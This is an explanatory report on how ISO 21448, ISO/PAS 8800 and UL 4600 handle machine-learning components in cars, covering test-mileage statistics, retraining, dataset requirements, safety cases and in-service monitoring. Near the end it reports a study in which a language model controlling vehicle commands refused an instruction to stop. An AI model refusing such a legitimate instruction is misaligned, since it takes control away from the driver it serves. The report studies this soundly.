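ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios into four areas, according to whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them.

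| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Known | Area 1: the sun blinds the camera, but a radar detects the woman and the car brakes | Area 2: engineers know that the camera misses people in low sun and have not yet fixed it |
| Unknown | Area 4: nobody has considered low sun on fresh snow, but the detector copes with it | Area 3: the camera also misses people when the sun reflects off a wet road, and nobody has found out |

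Developers try to shrink Areas 2 and 3. They search for triggering conditions by analysis and by driving, which moves scenarios from Area 3 to Area 2. They then move scenarios from Area 2 to Area 1 by changing the design, restricting the function or handing control back to the driver. In the glare example, they might add a radar or switch the function off when the sun is low and ahead. The 2022 edition added a clause on monitoring cars after sale, because some of Area 3 always remains when a car goes on sale.

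Retraining a learned component, however, can make a scenario that testers had already placed in Area 1 hazardous again. If retraining on images with glare makes the detector worse in fog, for example, nobody will know until the developer repeats the fog tests.

### What ISO 21448 contains on machine learning

ISO 21448 has included machine learning since its first version, the 2019 PAS *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*. Its introduction gives the inability of a function to correctly comprehend the situation as one example of a performance limit, and says this includes functions that use machine learning. The PAS also had an Annex G, "Implications for off-line training", which is training that a developer finishes before the model goes into the car. The annex starts on page 52 and the bibliography on page 54, so it fills at most two pages. An annex on acceptable false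 alarm rates in emergency braking fills about eight.

The PAS was mainly for emergency braking and driver assistance at Levels 1 and 2. Developers could consider it for higher levels, but ISO warned that they might need additional measures. The full standard, published in June 2022, extended the scope to all levels of driving automation. Its introduction describes perception failures, lack of robustness and unexpected decisions as particularly relevant to machine learning. One of its tables shows which standards cover each cause of hazards, and for functional insufficiencies of AI-based algorithms it lists only ISO 21448 itself.

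The successor to Annex G is section D.2, whose title Simkin gives as "Implications for Machine Learning". According to the contents list of ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), Annex D takes up about 20 pages and also covers other subjects, such as communication between vehicles. The standard's bibliography includes a 2019 paper on uncertainty in neural networks that Salay and Czarnecki co-wrote, so work by the critics of ISO 26262 reached the committee.

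Annex G and Annex D are both informative, so a developer can train a detector on poorly chosen data and ignore every recommendation in D.2 without breaching any requirement of Annex D. The main clauses of ISO 21448 bind anyone who claims to follow it, and they apply to a trained detector as much as to any other component. They require the developer to look for the detector's insufficiencies and triggering conditions, and to evaluate known and unknown scenarios. Since 2022, therefore, a full International Standard has required developers to deal with the consequences of a detector's errors, but it has required nothing specific about how they collect training data, train the detector or measure its performance.

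In 2018, when ISO 21448 was still a draft, Salay and Czarnecki observed that it covered performance limits in the hazard analysis and in whole-vehicle tests, but had no software-level counterpart to Part 6 of ISO 26262. Ullrich and colleagues concluded in 2024 that neither functional safety nor SOTIF sufficiently addressed the problems particular to AI. Pavlitska and colleagues checked both standards against five weaknesses of deep neural networks. They found none of the five in ISO 26262, but credited ISO 21448 with covering three: poor generalisation to new conditions, implausible outputs and lack of robustness. They also noted that neither standard explicitly mentions deep neural networks.

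### How many miles it takes to show safety

Under ISO 21448, developers set an acceptance criterion, such as one accident in a given number of kilometres, and a validation target, the test result that would show they had met it. They choose the numbers themselves, and these can be large.

The calculation that gave a requirement of about three million encounters with pedestrians also works for miles. If a car averages *F* fatal crashes per mile, its chance of driving *n* miles without a fatal crash is about *e*^(−*Fn*). That chance falls to 5% when *Fn* = ln 20, or about 3, so a developer who wants 95% confidence that the rate is below *F* needs about 3/*F* miles without a fatal crash.

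Kalra and Paddock's RAND Corporation study, *Driving to Safety* (2016), applied this to American roads, where 1.09 people died per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that its fatality rate is no higher, a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles (3 ÷ 1.09 per 100 million) without a death. That would take 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour.

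This is the most favourable case, because it assumes a perfect record. A car exactly as safe as the average human driver would cause about three deaths in 275 million miles, and would pass the test only about 5% of the time. A car twice as safe would pass about 22% of the time, and one ten times as safe about 74%. Kalra and Paddock therefore also calculated the miles needed if some crashes happen.

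| What the developer wants to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rate no higher than that of human drivers, with no failures in the test | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The true rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate lower than that of human drivers, if it is in fact 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

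To measure a death rate to within 20% at 95% confidence, a developer has to observe about 96 deaths. At the rate for human drivers, that takes 8.8 billion miles.

A larger fleet would cover the required miles sooner. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, one contributor accepted the arithmetic but questioned the fleet of 100 cars. If 100,000 cars each drove one hour a day for 250 days a year, they would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years instead of 400, and 275 million miles in under six months. But a fleet of that size consists of cars already in use, so the evidence would arrive after deployment. By the end of 2025, more than five years after it opened to the public, Waymo had driven 170.7 million miles without a human driver, or 62% of the 275 million.

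Developers can also reduce the required mileage by measuring an event more common than death. If one missed pedestrian in a hundred led to a death, the limit on misses could be a hundred times the limit on deaths, and 2.75 million miles without a miss would be enough. ISO 21448 allows this kind of conversion, but the developer needs evidence for the one-in-a-hundred figure.

### Starting again after each retraining

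All these calculations assume the car's failure rate stays the same throughout the test. Retraining may change the rate, so strictly the count should restart from zero after each retraining. Salay and colleagues point out that training the same network twice on the same data can produce two different models, which makes it hard to reuse parts of an earlier safety assessment.

A company that updates its software often cannot meet the requirement by driving alone. About 3,000 cars, the number in Waymo's December 2025 recall, would have to drive day and night at 25 miles per hour for five months to cover 275 million miles. If the company released a new model every month, it would replace each one after about a fifth of that distance. Waymo's 170.7 million miles also accumulated over time, so they are weaker evidence about the version on the road today.

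A developer who treats every retrained model as entirely new is probably too cautious. Two versions of a detector that share most of their training data are likely to behave alike in most scenes, so miles driven with the old version are some evidence about the new one. It is difficult to judge how much, because changes are hardest to notice in the rare scenes that matter most for safety. Ullrich and colleagues favour retraining at intervals, using the same model across the whole fleet and renewing its approval regularly, and compare this to Germany's periodic vehicle inspections. They concede that this approach would take a great deal of computing.

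Recorded driving makes the problem easier for a detector. A developer can store camera images from past drives and run each new model over them, because the detector's output cannot change what the camera recorded. If a retrained detector produced no false alarms in 30,000 hours of recordings, about as many hours as Mobileye had for emergency braking, the developer could claim with 95% confidence that the detector produces fewer than one false alarm per 10,000 hours. The claim gets weaker each time the developer uses the same recordings to choose between models, and it holds only for conditions like those in the recordings.

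Even this shortcut mostly fails with end-to-end driving. Once the new model brakes or steers differently from the car that made the recording, the rest of the recording no longer shows what its cameras would have captured, so the developer has to rely on simulation or drive the miles again.

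## What ISO/PAS 8800 asks of a machine-learning component

ISO 21448 covered the gathering of training data and the training itself only in an informative annex. ISO/PAS 8800 sets requirements for both. ISO lists the document at 172 pages, of which about 110 are main clauses and about 60 are informative annexes and bibliography. A developer who claims to follow it must plan how to gather and check data, test the trained model against pass or fail criteria, and approve the model again after changing it. The developer also chooses those criteria, because ISO doesn't set them. It sets no limit, for example, on how many pedestrians a detector may miss.

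### How three standards divide the work

ISO/PAS 8800 defines AI safety as "absence of unreasonable risk due to AI errors caused by faults and functional insufficiencies", according to slides from Jama Software (2025), which sells tools for managing requirements. ISO 26262 covers faults, and ISO 21448 covers functional insufficiencies. ISO/PAS 8800 adapts ISO 26262 and extends ISO 21448, so a company cannot apply it alone.

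*AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI system as containing one or more components, which can be trained models or ordinary programs that prepare a model's input or process its output. ISO/PAS 8800 covers the AI system as a whole and the models in it, while ISO 26262 covers the ordinary programs and the rest of the vehicle function. In a pedestrian detector, for example, the trained network comes under ISO/PAS 8800, but the code that resizes camera images stays under ISO 26262.

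ISO/PAS 8800 also covers some AI that ISO 21448 doesn't, such as an engine controller that uses a model to improve performance and doesn't need information about what is on the road. ISO/PAS 8800 leaves out hazard and risk analysis, which ISO assigns to vehicle-level work under the two older standards.

A component with a low functional safety rating can still fall within the scope of ISO/PAS 8800. In *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues at the chipmaker Qualcomm describe a car on an ordinary road beside a motorway. Its perception software wrongly places it on the motorway and offers the driver hands-off steering. They rate the hazard S2, E2 and C2, a total of only 6, so its functional safety rating is QM. But ISO 21448 requires a closer look at any hazard whose severity and controllability ratings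 are both above zero. If the remaining risk is too high and a trained model contributes to it, the developer also needs ISO/PAS 8800.

### From a missed stop sign to a requirement on the model

Under ISO/PAS 8800, the vehicle team first gives the AI team safety requirements. The AI team refines them, prepares data, trains and tests a model, and then monitors it in use. If the AI system cannot meet a requirement, or meets it only in some conditions, the AI team must report this to the vehicle team, which can restrict where the car operates or add another sensor.

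The most detailed public example is *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), which follows a stop-sign detector through one pass of the cycle. The paper was published by BSI, the British national standards body. Hawkins, of the University of York, sits on the British committee that mirrors ISO's Subcommittee 32, so he explains the document as an insider.

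| Step | What the example specifies |
| --- | --- |
| Vehicle-level limit | A permissible number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles, with no figure given |
| Requirements on the component | Detect the sign in 95% of frames within 80 metres; report a sign that is not there in fewer than 1% of frames; place the sign within 1.2 metres of its true position |
| Requirements on the model | Mean average precision of at least 0.90, across set ranges of rain, fog, glare, daylight, obstruction and damage to the sign |
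| Requirements on the data | Five, covering relevance, accuracy, balance and completeness |
| Evidence | The chosen model keeps a score of 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5 |

The vehicle team gets from the first row to the second by dividing the permitted misses by the number of stop signs a car meets in 1,000 miles. The result is the permitted chance of missing any one sign. Because the camera records each sign in many frames, the team then works out how many detections the car needs and how far from the sign it needs them, given the car's speed and how well it brakes on a bad surface.

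Hawkins describes this reasoning without calculating an example, and the 95% figure alone does not determine how many signs the car misses. Suppose the car approaches a stop sign at 30 miles per hour with a camera that takes ten frames a second. It covers the last 80 metres in six seconds and records about 60 frames. If the detector's misses are spread evenly, it misses the sign in about three frames and the car stops every time. But if a branch hides one sign in 20 for the whole approach, and the detector finds all the others in every frame, the detector still meets the 95% requirement and the car drives through the hidden signs. The vehicle team would need a separate limit on how many signs the detector misses throughout the approach.

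The limit on false detections also depends on other software. At ten frames a second, a 1% error rate produces a false stop-sign detection every ten seconds on average, so the car must wait for several consistent detections before it brakes.

Mean average precision, the measure in the third row, combines how many real signs the detector finds with how many of its reports are right. A report counts as right only if the predicted box overlaps the true one enough. The overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. A box that is five pixels too far to one side scores 0.6 for a sign 20 pixels wide and about 0.9 for a sign 100 pixels wide.

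An overlap score therefore does not convert directly into metres. Hawkins says the developer must justify the 0.90 threshold by showing that it satisfies all three component requirements, including the 1.2-metre limit, but his example does not include that calculation.

### What the data must contain

The longest clause in ISO/PAS 8800, at about 16 pages, covers data. It applies the V-shaped process to datasets. Developers write requirements for the data, design and build the dataset, then verify it against the requirements and validate it for its intended use. They maintain it afterwards as conditions on the road change. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) lists nine properties that ISO/PAS 8800 uses to judge a dataset, including completeness and independence. A dataset with no night-time images is incomplete if the car will drive at night. Training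 and test sets are not independent if a developer puts successive frames of one video into both, because the model is then tested on almost the same images it was trained on. The paper describes a study of two public driving datasets whose training and test sets often covered the same streets. When the researchers separated the locations, the models' scores fell significantly.

Dataset safety analysis looks for such weaknesses before they reach the model. In one method that Abbaspour and colleagues recommend, analysts apply guide words such as "no", "less" and "wrong" to each property of the data. For pedestrians, "no" might lead analysts to notice that nobody collected images of people at night, and "wrong" that annotators drew boxes around the wrong objects. In another method, analysts start with a collision and work backwards to the missing or mislabelled examples that could have caused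 it.

Hawkins's stop-sign example is for a car that will drive in Britain, but it uses about 52,000 images of 43 classes of traffic sign taken on German roads.

| Data requirement | How the team meets it |
| --- | --- |
| Images represent those from the car's own camera | The camera differs, but has comparable performance and the same resolution |
| All signs are ones found on British roads | The team removes signs that do not apply in Britain |
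| Each box encloses the whole sign, even if something hides part of it | The team trains its labellers and checks random samples |
| Every type of sign has the same number of samples | The team merges rare wildlife warnings into one class and discards surplus speed-limit signs |
| The samples include every viable combination of conditions | The team adds synthetic images because heavy rain is too rare |

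These answers vary in strength. Removing German signs makes the remaining images relevant, but doesn't supply any missing British signs. The last requirement is especially hard to meet. The example has four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of daylight, obstruction and damage, which gives 1,728 combinations. One image of each combination for each of the 43 classes would take 74,304 images, more than the whole dataset. Some combinations are not viable, which lowers the total, but one image of each remaining combination would still be weak evidence. Hawkins reports only the shortage of heavy rain, so his example does not show that the team met the requirement.

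### Design measures and safety cages

For the design, the developer must justify the choice of AI technology, add measures that reduce the risk from its errors, and argue that the combination works. Hawkins uses an existing type of object detector and starts from the weights of a model previously used in an autonomous truck. His team trains many candidates, discards those that fail either model requirement, and chooses the one with the best balance between missed signs and false detections.

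An annex lists further measures, which in the August 2024 draft included redundant architectures, ways to recognise inputs unlike the training data, and maps of which parts of an image influenced the output. The annex is informative, so a developer does not have to use any of them if other measures are sufficient.

Skoglund and colleagues recommend a "safety cage", in which a simple program without AI can block the output of a trained model. In their example, a model estimates the charge in an electric car's battery. If it underestimates the charge, the battery may overcharge and catch fire. A monitor that measures only voltage and temperature can override the estimate before that happens. Engineers can develop this monitor under ISO 26262.

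Skoglund and colleagues warn that the model remains partly responsible for safety unless the monitor can catch all its failures. A thermometer can show that a battery is overheating without any trained model, but this condition is a serious limit for perception because a monitor that checks for missed pedestrians has to detect pedestrians itself.

### Testing, safety analysis and the argument

Developers must test each AI component that can run on its own, then test the assembled AI system, and finally check that the AI system meets the vehicle team's requirements once it is part of the larger system. Every component test needs a pass/fail criterion. Skoglund and colleagues suggest also using methods made for trained models, such as searching for inputs likely to cause errors, adding noise to the input, and reporting accuracy with a confidence interval.

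In the stop-sign example, people who did not develop the model assemble the verification data. They add cases that are hard for human drivers, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light. The model keeps its score of 0.90 until the artificial haze reaches 0.5. Hawkins does not say how dense a real fog this represents, although the model requirement covers fog up to "high". He also does not give the number of verification images or a confidence interval, so a reader cannot tell how reliable the pass is. If the model fails in thick fog, he suggests the vehicle team could limit the car to lighter fog.

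When a test fails, safety analysis traces the error to its cause. Skoglund and colleagues note that the cause may lie in the requirements, the dataset or the model's design, and the developer then changes whichever is at fault.

All the results go into an assurance argument, which is a safety case for the AI system alone. It starts from the claim that the system meets its safety requirements and supports it with smaller claims about the data, the design and the tests. The draft's example also marks where the developer defends an assumption, an inference or a piece of evidence. The claim that a different camera is similar enough would be a good candidate for such a defense.

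### After the car is sold

ISO/PAS 8800 requires developers to monitor the AI system in use and to have a way to respond to unacceptable risks. Its table of contents includes field data collection, periodic re-evaluation of the assurance argument, and a subsection on retraining, re-validation, re-approval and redeployment. According to Abbaspour and colleagues' paper on hands-off driving, a developer must re-approve any modified AI system before it returns to operation. The company presumably gives this approval itself, since a voluntary document cannot oblige a public authority to act.

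This closes a gap in the older standards, at least on paper. A company that claims conformity cannot retrain its detector and send it to customers under the previous version's approval. However, the subsection on retraining takes up two pages at most, and Hawkins's example ends before the car goes on sale. Neither settles how much of the old evidence a developer may keep. If the stop-sign team retrained its model to perform better in haze, it would still have to decide how many of the other combinations of conditions to test again.

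### Why the drafters stayed general

ISO/PAS 8800 contains few specifics. Its introduction says that AI has too many uses in cars, with different safety requirements, and is changing too fast for anyone to write detailed requirements that would guarantee an acceptable risk. The document therefore concentrates on principles for building a safety argument specific to each project. Its scope statement adds that it does not focus on the details of particular methods, such as deep neural networks.

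Both reasons are somewhat persuasive. No single accuracy figure could suit both a battery estimator and a stop-sign detector. If the drafters had written detailed rules for object detectors in 2022, those rules would have come out after Tesla released an end-to-end system.

ISO/PAS 8800 is also less neutral than its scope statement suggests. One annex explains how to identify software units inside neural networks, and another lists typical performance metrics for machine learning. A third reviews ISO 26262 for parts that do not fit machine learning, much as Salay and colleagues did in 2017.

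Joyce, Ghahremani and colleagues (2025), who work for a safety consultancy, see the generality of ISO/PAS 8800 as a strength. *Why ISO/PAS 8800 is pivotal across all technology sectors including aerospace* argues that so little of the specification is particular to cars that other industries could use it until they have their own guidance.

The drawback is that conformity reveals little about how safe a component is. For example, in their paper on hands-off driving, Abbaspour and colleagues require the model that locates the car to be right at least 99% of the time and to make no more than one false classification in ten hours. They also require it to update its confidence at least five times a second. If each update counts as a classification, the model would make at least 180,000 classifications in ten hours, and 99% accuracy would allow at least 1,800 errors, where the other limit allows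 one. Abbaspour and colleagues present the numbers only as a proof of concept, but a real team could make the same mistake and would have no ISO figures to check its own against.

### Who turns the vehicle's risk into a target?

Engineers who had to get an automated car approved make a more fundamental criticism. In *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025) describe the methods behind BMW's first Level 3 system, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 kilometres per hour. They argue that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes somebody has already converted the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into targets for the AI component. They also argue that ISO 21448 calls for this conversion at Level 3 and above but is vague about how to do it.

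Perception failures are easier to tolerate when a human is driving. In one example of a lane-keeping system, a simple limiter prevents violent steering, and the driver can correct gentler errors. The acceptable rate might then be one failure in 1,000 hours, which a developer could demonstrate with about 3,000 hours of failure-free driving. At Level 3, the driver is no longer a dependable backup, so perception has to meet a much stricter target.

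BMW designed the system so that engineers could measure its parts separately and combine the results. Werling and colleagues illustrate this with three sensors, any two of which can trigger the brakes. The sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 people in 1,000 encounters with pedestrians, which gives estimated failure rates of 1, 2 and 3 in 1,002. If the failures are independent, the chance that at least two sensors fail together is about 1.1 in 100,000. Testing only the whole system would take about 100,000 successful stops to support the same estimate, or 100 times as much data.

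This reduction in testing depends heavily on the sensors failing independently. If some condition, such as heavy spray, blinded two sensors at once in one encounter in 10,000, the failure rate would be ten times higher, and testing 1,000 encounters would probably not reveal the problem. Werling and colleagues assume independence only as a first step, and in their full method they also study how the sensors' performances depend on each other.

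ISO could reply that it deliberately excluded hazard and risk analysis from ISO/PAS 8800, but that answers the criticism only if another document covers it. The stop-sign example supports the critics because it gives no number for the vehicle-level limit and doesn't show how the 95% requirement was derived. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) reports a similar gap in the research literature, where a survey of ways to specify safety requirements for learned components did not address how to derive them from the whole system's safety objectives. The criticism matters most for automated driving and less for driver assistance, which accounts for most of the learned components on the road.

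### How far it fits end-to-end driving

ISO/PAS 8800 formally applies to end-to-end driving, because ISO does not restrict it to particular AI methods or vehicle functions. In practice, how well it fits depends on what developers can still observe inside the network. In the dataset paper, Abbaspour and colleagues distinguish modular end-to-end systems, which still have identifiable parts for perception and planning, from systems with no explicit perception task. A developer could still measure how well a modular system detects stop signs, but a good score would not prove that the planning part uses those detections properly.

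Without explicit perception, there are no boxes to compare with the true ones, so the 0.90 score and the 1.2-metre limit from the stop-sign example no longer apply. The developer can only require that the car stops. The developer then doesn't have to divide the vehicle's risk among components, the step that Werling and colleagues found missing, but needs more test data. To show with 95% confidence that the car misses fewer than one stop sign in 10,000, a developer would need about 30,000 approaches without a miss.

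The clause on data is easier to apply. A developer can still check that the training videos include fog, night and hidden signs. But where the network learns by imitating human drivers, their driving serves as the labels. Checking a label then means judging whether the driver handled the situation well, which is much harder than checking whether a box encloses a sign.

*A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025), whose authors include an engineer from Wayve, reaches a similar view of standards in general. It says the safety of an end-to-end system is difficult to justify by standards alone, because no validated standards exist for such a system. It proposes a broader safety case that also records the objections to each claim and the developer's answers.

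General-purpose language models fit ISO/PAS 8800 even less well, because the carmaker does not train them. Feakins, Habli and colleagues (2026), in *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, tested four of them in an open-source program that turns a driver's spoken requests into vehicle commands. They gave each model 30 requests covering motorways, junctions and parking. One model refused an instruction to stop, and some took many seconds to respond.

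For the first problem, ISO/PAS 8800 asks for "value alignment", which includes behaviour that matches what people intend the system to do, but Feakins and colleagues found only a few short sections on it. One method it suggests is reward modelling, which shapes a model's behaviour during training, but the model's supplier usually controls that step. The carmaker has the same difficulty with the clause on data, because it cannot trace safety requirements to a training set it has never seen.

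## UL 4600: stating goals instead of methods, and revising often

UL 4600 addresses the whole vehicle, while ISO/PAS 8800 covers the AI inside it and leaves the vehicle's acceptable risk to other documents. A developer who claims to follow UL 4600 must write a safety case arguing that the vehicle is acceptably safe with no human supervising it, and must keep checking that argument once the vehicle is in service.

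Underwriters Laboratories published the first edition of UL 4600 in April 2020, and it covered machine learning from the start. That was four years and eight months before ISO/PAS 8800 came out and six months before Waymo opened its driverless taxis to everyone in its Phoenix service area. Revised editions followed in 2022 and 2023, but no fourth edition has appeared.

### Requirements and prompts

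UL 4600 is long because most of it lists things a developer might forget. The first edition ran to 281 pages, according to Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*. Each clause states a requirement, followed by "prompt elements" graded mandatory, required, highly recommended or recommended. The prompts include lightning striking a moving vehicle and black tyre treads on a freshly paved black road. Koopman told Mobility Engineering that people mistake the length for a burden, when developers only have to address the prompts relevant to their vehicle.

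Developers must also justify what they leave out. UL (2023) gives the example of a developer who excludes snow from the operational design domain. Because snow could still start falling during a trip, the developer argues that the vehicle can stop in its lane, and presents evidence that snow is so rare in the area that an occasional stopped vehicle is an acceptable risk.

Several parts of the standard apply to learned components, and its scope includes the effects of inaccurate, incomplete or biased training data. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) examined the draft the committee voted on and found sections on sensing, perception and machine learning. One clause requires the developer to show that perception works acceptably well, with evidence that includes at least the false negative rate (how often the system misses an object) and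 the false positive rate (how often it reports one that isn't there). According to the draft's archive record, Underwriters Laboratories' *UL 4600 Voting Version December 2019* (2019), the vast majority of the draft's content is identical to the first edition.

UL 4600 also encourages developers to add up the risks of the whole vehicle. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) says that carmakers usually treat each hazard separately and call the system safe when no single hazard poses an unreasonable risk. The two approaches can give very different answers. If a vehicle has 200 hazards and each causes harm once in 100 million hours, together they cause harm once in 500,000 hours.

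The standard does not cover how well a human can supervise a system or take over from it, so it applies to Waymo's taxis but not to Tesla's Autopilot or to most cars with learned perception. Koopman's *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, last updated in September 2021, adds that the standard does cover the parts of a Level 3 system that do not involve the driver.

### A safety case for a pedestrian detector

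A safety case consists of claims about a system's properties, arguments for believing those claims, and evidence, such as tests or simulations, that supports the arguments. *Automated Vehicle Safety Update for 2021* (Koopman, 2021) splits its pedestrian example into three claims: the system detects pedestrians, manoeuvres around them, and stops if it cannot. The fragment below develops the first claim for a learned detector in a driverless taxi. Its details and numbers are invented.

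| Part | Content |
| --- | --- |
| Claim | On town streets, by day and night, the camera's detector misses fewer than one pedestrian in 100,000 |
| Argument | The detector found every pedestrian in a large test, and the test encounters resemble those the taxi will have in service |
| Evidence | 300,000 independent encounters, recorded on the taxi's routes one summer, without a miss |
| Defeating observation | In the first 50,000 encounters in service, the lidar finds four people whom the camera missed, all in hooded rain capes |

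The test supports the claim with 95% confidence, because 3 divided by 300,000 is one in 100,000, but the observation contradicts it. At a rate of one miss in 100,000, the taxi would miss an average of 0.5 people in 50,000 encounters, and the chance of four or more misses is about 0.2%. Since nobody miscounted in the test, the mistake must be in the second half of the argument. The summer recordings contained too few rain capes to represent a whole year.

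The main advantage of writing the argument down is that it gives the developer a stated assumption to check, which a record of passed tests alone would not. The developer can now add images of rain capes and retrain the detector, but must also justify the new version. The testing company UL (2023) explains that the safety case must show an appropriate level of safety for the first vehicle and for each software update.

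A safety case can also fail because a claim is missing. Koopman and Widen describe a real crash in which a robotaxi braked hard but struck a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. The taxi stopped, lost track of the person, and then pulled over with the person trapped underneath. A claim that the taxi stops when it cannot manoeuvre would have been true, but the developer also needed to claim and show that a taxi stays where it is after a collision until it has located the person.

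### Checking the case in service

UL 4600 requires safety performance indicators, measurements that show whether the claims in a safety case still hold. In the fragment above, one indicator would be the number of people the lidar detects but the camera misses. Koopman also suggests counting how often a vehicle enters the buffer zone around a pedestrian, how often several sensors fail together, and how many defects turn up at inspections. When an indicator triggers an alert, the developer looks for the root cause and corrects it. Fratrik and Nneji (2020), who presented the standard to a mining-safety group, list training data among the possible causes.

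Indicators can miss some failures. For example, comparing the camera with the lidar will not count anyone whom both missed. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) notes that the standard and the literature around it give many examples of indicators but often leave unstated how each one contributes to safety. The paper, written partly by engineers from Volkswagen's companies, proposes a standard form of argument to fill this gap, along with "meta-SPIs" that monitor whether the indicators themselves perform as expected.

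The process ends with two assessments of the safety case, first by the development team itself and then by an independent assessor. The assessor may work for the same company, although Koopman encourages developers to hire an outside firm. When the assessor signs off, Koopman told Mobility Engineering, "the only people that know about it are the people in the room". The developer receives no certificate and does not have to show the safety case to anyone outside the company.

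### From a talk to a standard in two years

The project began on 26 April 2018 at an Underwriters Laboratories event. Mike Wagner, chief executive of Edge Case Research, an autonomous-systems safety company, gave a talk on self-driving vehicles. A month earlier, an Uber test car had killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. After the event, Deborah Prince, a standards programme manager at Underwriters Laboratories, began discussing a possible standard with Wagner. Koopman, then Edge Case's chief technology officer, wrote the original proposal.

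Underwriters Laboratories introduced a draft in March 2019, had a version ready for voting that December, and published the standard on 1 April 2020, 23 months after Wagner's talk. ISO, by comparison, allows a project 36 months just to reach the approval stage. The drafters could draw on companies' existing work. For example, Uber's self-driving unit put its safety case framework into the public domain in July 2019, and its head of safety was among the first members of the panel.

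Edge Case had a commercial interest in the outcome. Fratrik and Nneji said in a talk for the company that developers need products to collect the evidence for a safety case.

Thirty-one experts voted on the first edition, after outsiders had submitted hundreds of comments. The voters came from developers and suppliers such as Argo AI, Aurora, Intel, Nissan and Uber, and from the insurer Liberty Mutual, the Center for Auto Safety, the US Department of Transportation and several universities. UL, a for-profit company that sells assessments, was also on the voting panel.

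Current committee rules are meant to stop any one interest from dominating. Under ULSE's *ANSI Accredited Procedures* (2025), an organisation normally has one vote, and no category of interest may hold more than half the votes. ULSE aims for no more than a third. But manufacturers and their supply chain count as separate categories, so even within that target they could together hold two-thirds of the votes.

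### Three editions, then a pause

| Edition | Published | Main changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First | 1 April 2020 | New standard, with light road vehicles as its detailed example |
| Second | 15 March 2022 | A stronger role for the independent assessor; revised requirements on safety cases, hazards, sensors and object tracking; a new requirement that authorised occupants can always get out safely |
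| Third | 17 March 2023 | Trucks; a more precise definition of one kind of safety performance indicator; requirements on behaviour after an incident |

The second edition's most important change was to assessment. In the first edition, the independent assessor mainly audited whether the safety case was complete and traceable. Since 2022 the assessor has also had to examine the safety case's technical substance, according to *ANSI/UL 4600 Version 2 (2022)*, a blog post from the day the second edition was published. Seven task groups drafted the changes, and the post describes most of them as clarifications and helpful detail.

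Trucks were originally going to have their own standard, UL 4600-2. UL Standards & Engagement's *Second Edition of UL 4600 Published* reports that panel members found too little difference between automated trucks and cars to justify a separate standard, so the publisher merged the two panels. Work on the third edition was due to begin in April 2022, and the edition came out 11 months later. It covered trucks and the hazards emergency crews face at a crash, such as vehicle functions that switch on by themselves while people are working around the vehicle.

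Up to this point the publisher had roughly kept to its plan. In 2020 it expected to update the standard about once a year, and in 2021 Koopman wrote of every year or two. But in June 2026 ANSI still listed the third edition, from 2023, as the most recent. That edition was then 39 months old, and the first three editions had all come out within 35 months. By early December 2026, nearly 45 months after the third edition, there was still no sign of a fourth.

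The publisher does not appear to have given a reason. Koopman had warned that updating the standard too often would force developers to keep reworking their safety cases, and this warning may have made the committee more cautious. ISO has also issued its own document on automated driving safety, ISO/TS 5083, which may have drawn effort away from UL 4600. UL 4600 is still in use, since *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (Mudunuri, Almasri and Fan, 2026) recommends applying the two together.

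A long pause between editions matters more than it would have a few years ago because ULSE no longer formally interprets its standards. Anyone who finds a requirement unclear has to propose a change to the text, so the requirement stays unclear without a new edition.

### What the revisions did for machine learning

Neither revision's official list of changes includes machine learning. The closest items are the 2022 changes to the requirements on sensors and object tracking, which are in the same part of the standard as those on machine learning. Otherwise the revisions changed who assesses the case, which vehicles it covers and what happens after a crash.

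That could mean the 2020 requirements were general enough not to need changing. It is hard to tell, because the largest change in the technology since then was Tesla's end-to-end software, which first reached customers in January 2024, ten months after the third and last edition. UL 4600 therefore shows that a committee can revise a safety standard within a year, but not whether it can do so in response to a new kind of learned component.

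When the first edition of UL 4600 came out, a vice-president at Underwriters Laboratories (2020) called it an example of "standardization keeping pace with emerging industries". The dates support that claim for driverless taxis in 2020. The standard has stayed up to date since then only if its goals outlast the technology.

### Why goals might outlast methods

In the same FAQ, Koopman answers the objection that 2020 was too early for a standard. He argues that UL 4600 cannot lock in outdated technology because it requires no specific technology or design approach. The full argument has four premises:

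1. A requirement becomes outdated when it depends on a technology or method that engineers have stopped using.
2. A goal-based requirement states a result and does not depend on any technology or method.
3. The results people want from a vehicle stay the same when the technology changes.
4. Developers can find evidence that a new technology achieves those results, and assessors can judge that evidence.

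If all four are true, a goal-based requirement remains useful however the technology develops.

ISO 26262 supports the first premise, since roughly 14 of its 34 techniques for software units made no sense for a trained model. The second premise is largely true of UL 4600. UL points out that the standard does not require lidar or a set number of test miles. Waymo's engineers had good reason to watch for design restrictions, and the company's 2020 paper *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* calls the standard goal-based, technology-agnostic and explicitly non-prescriptive about the overall design process.

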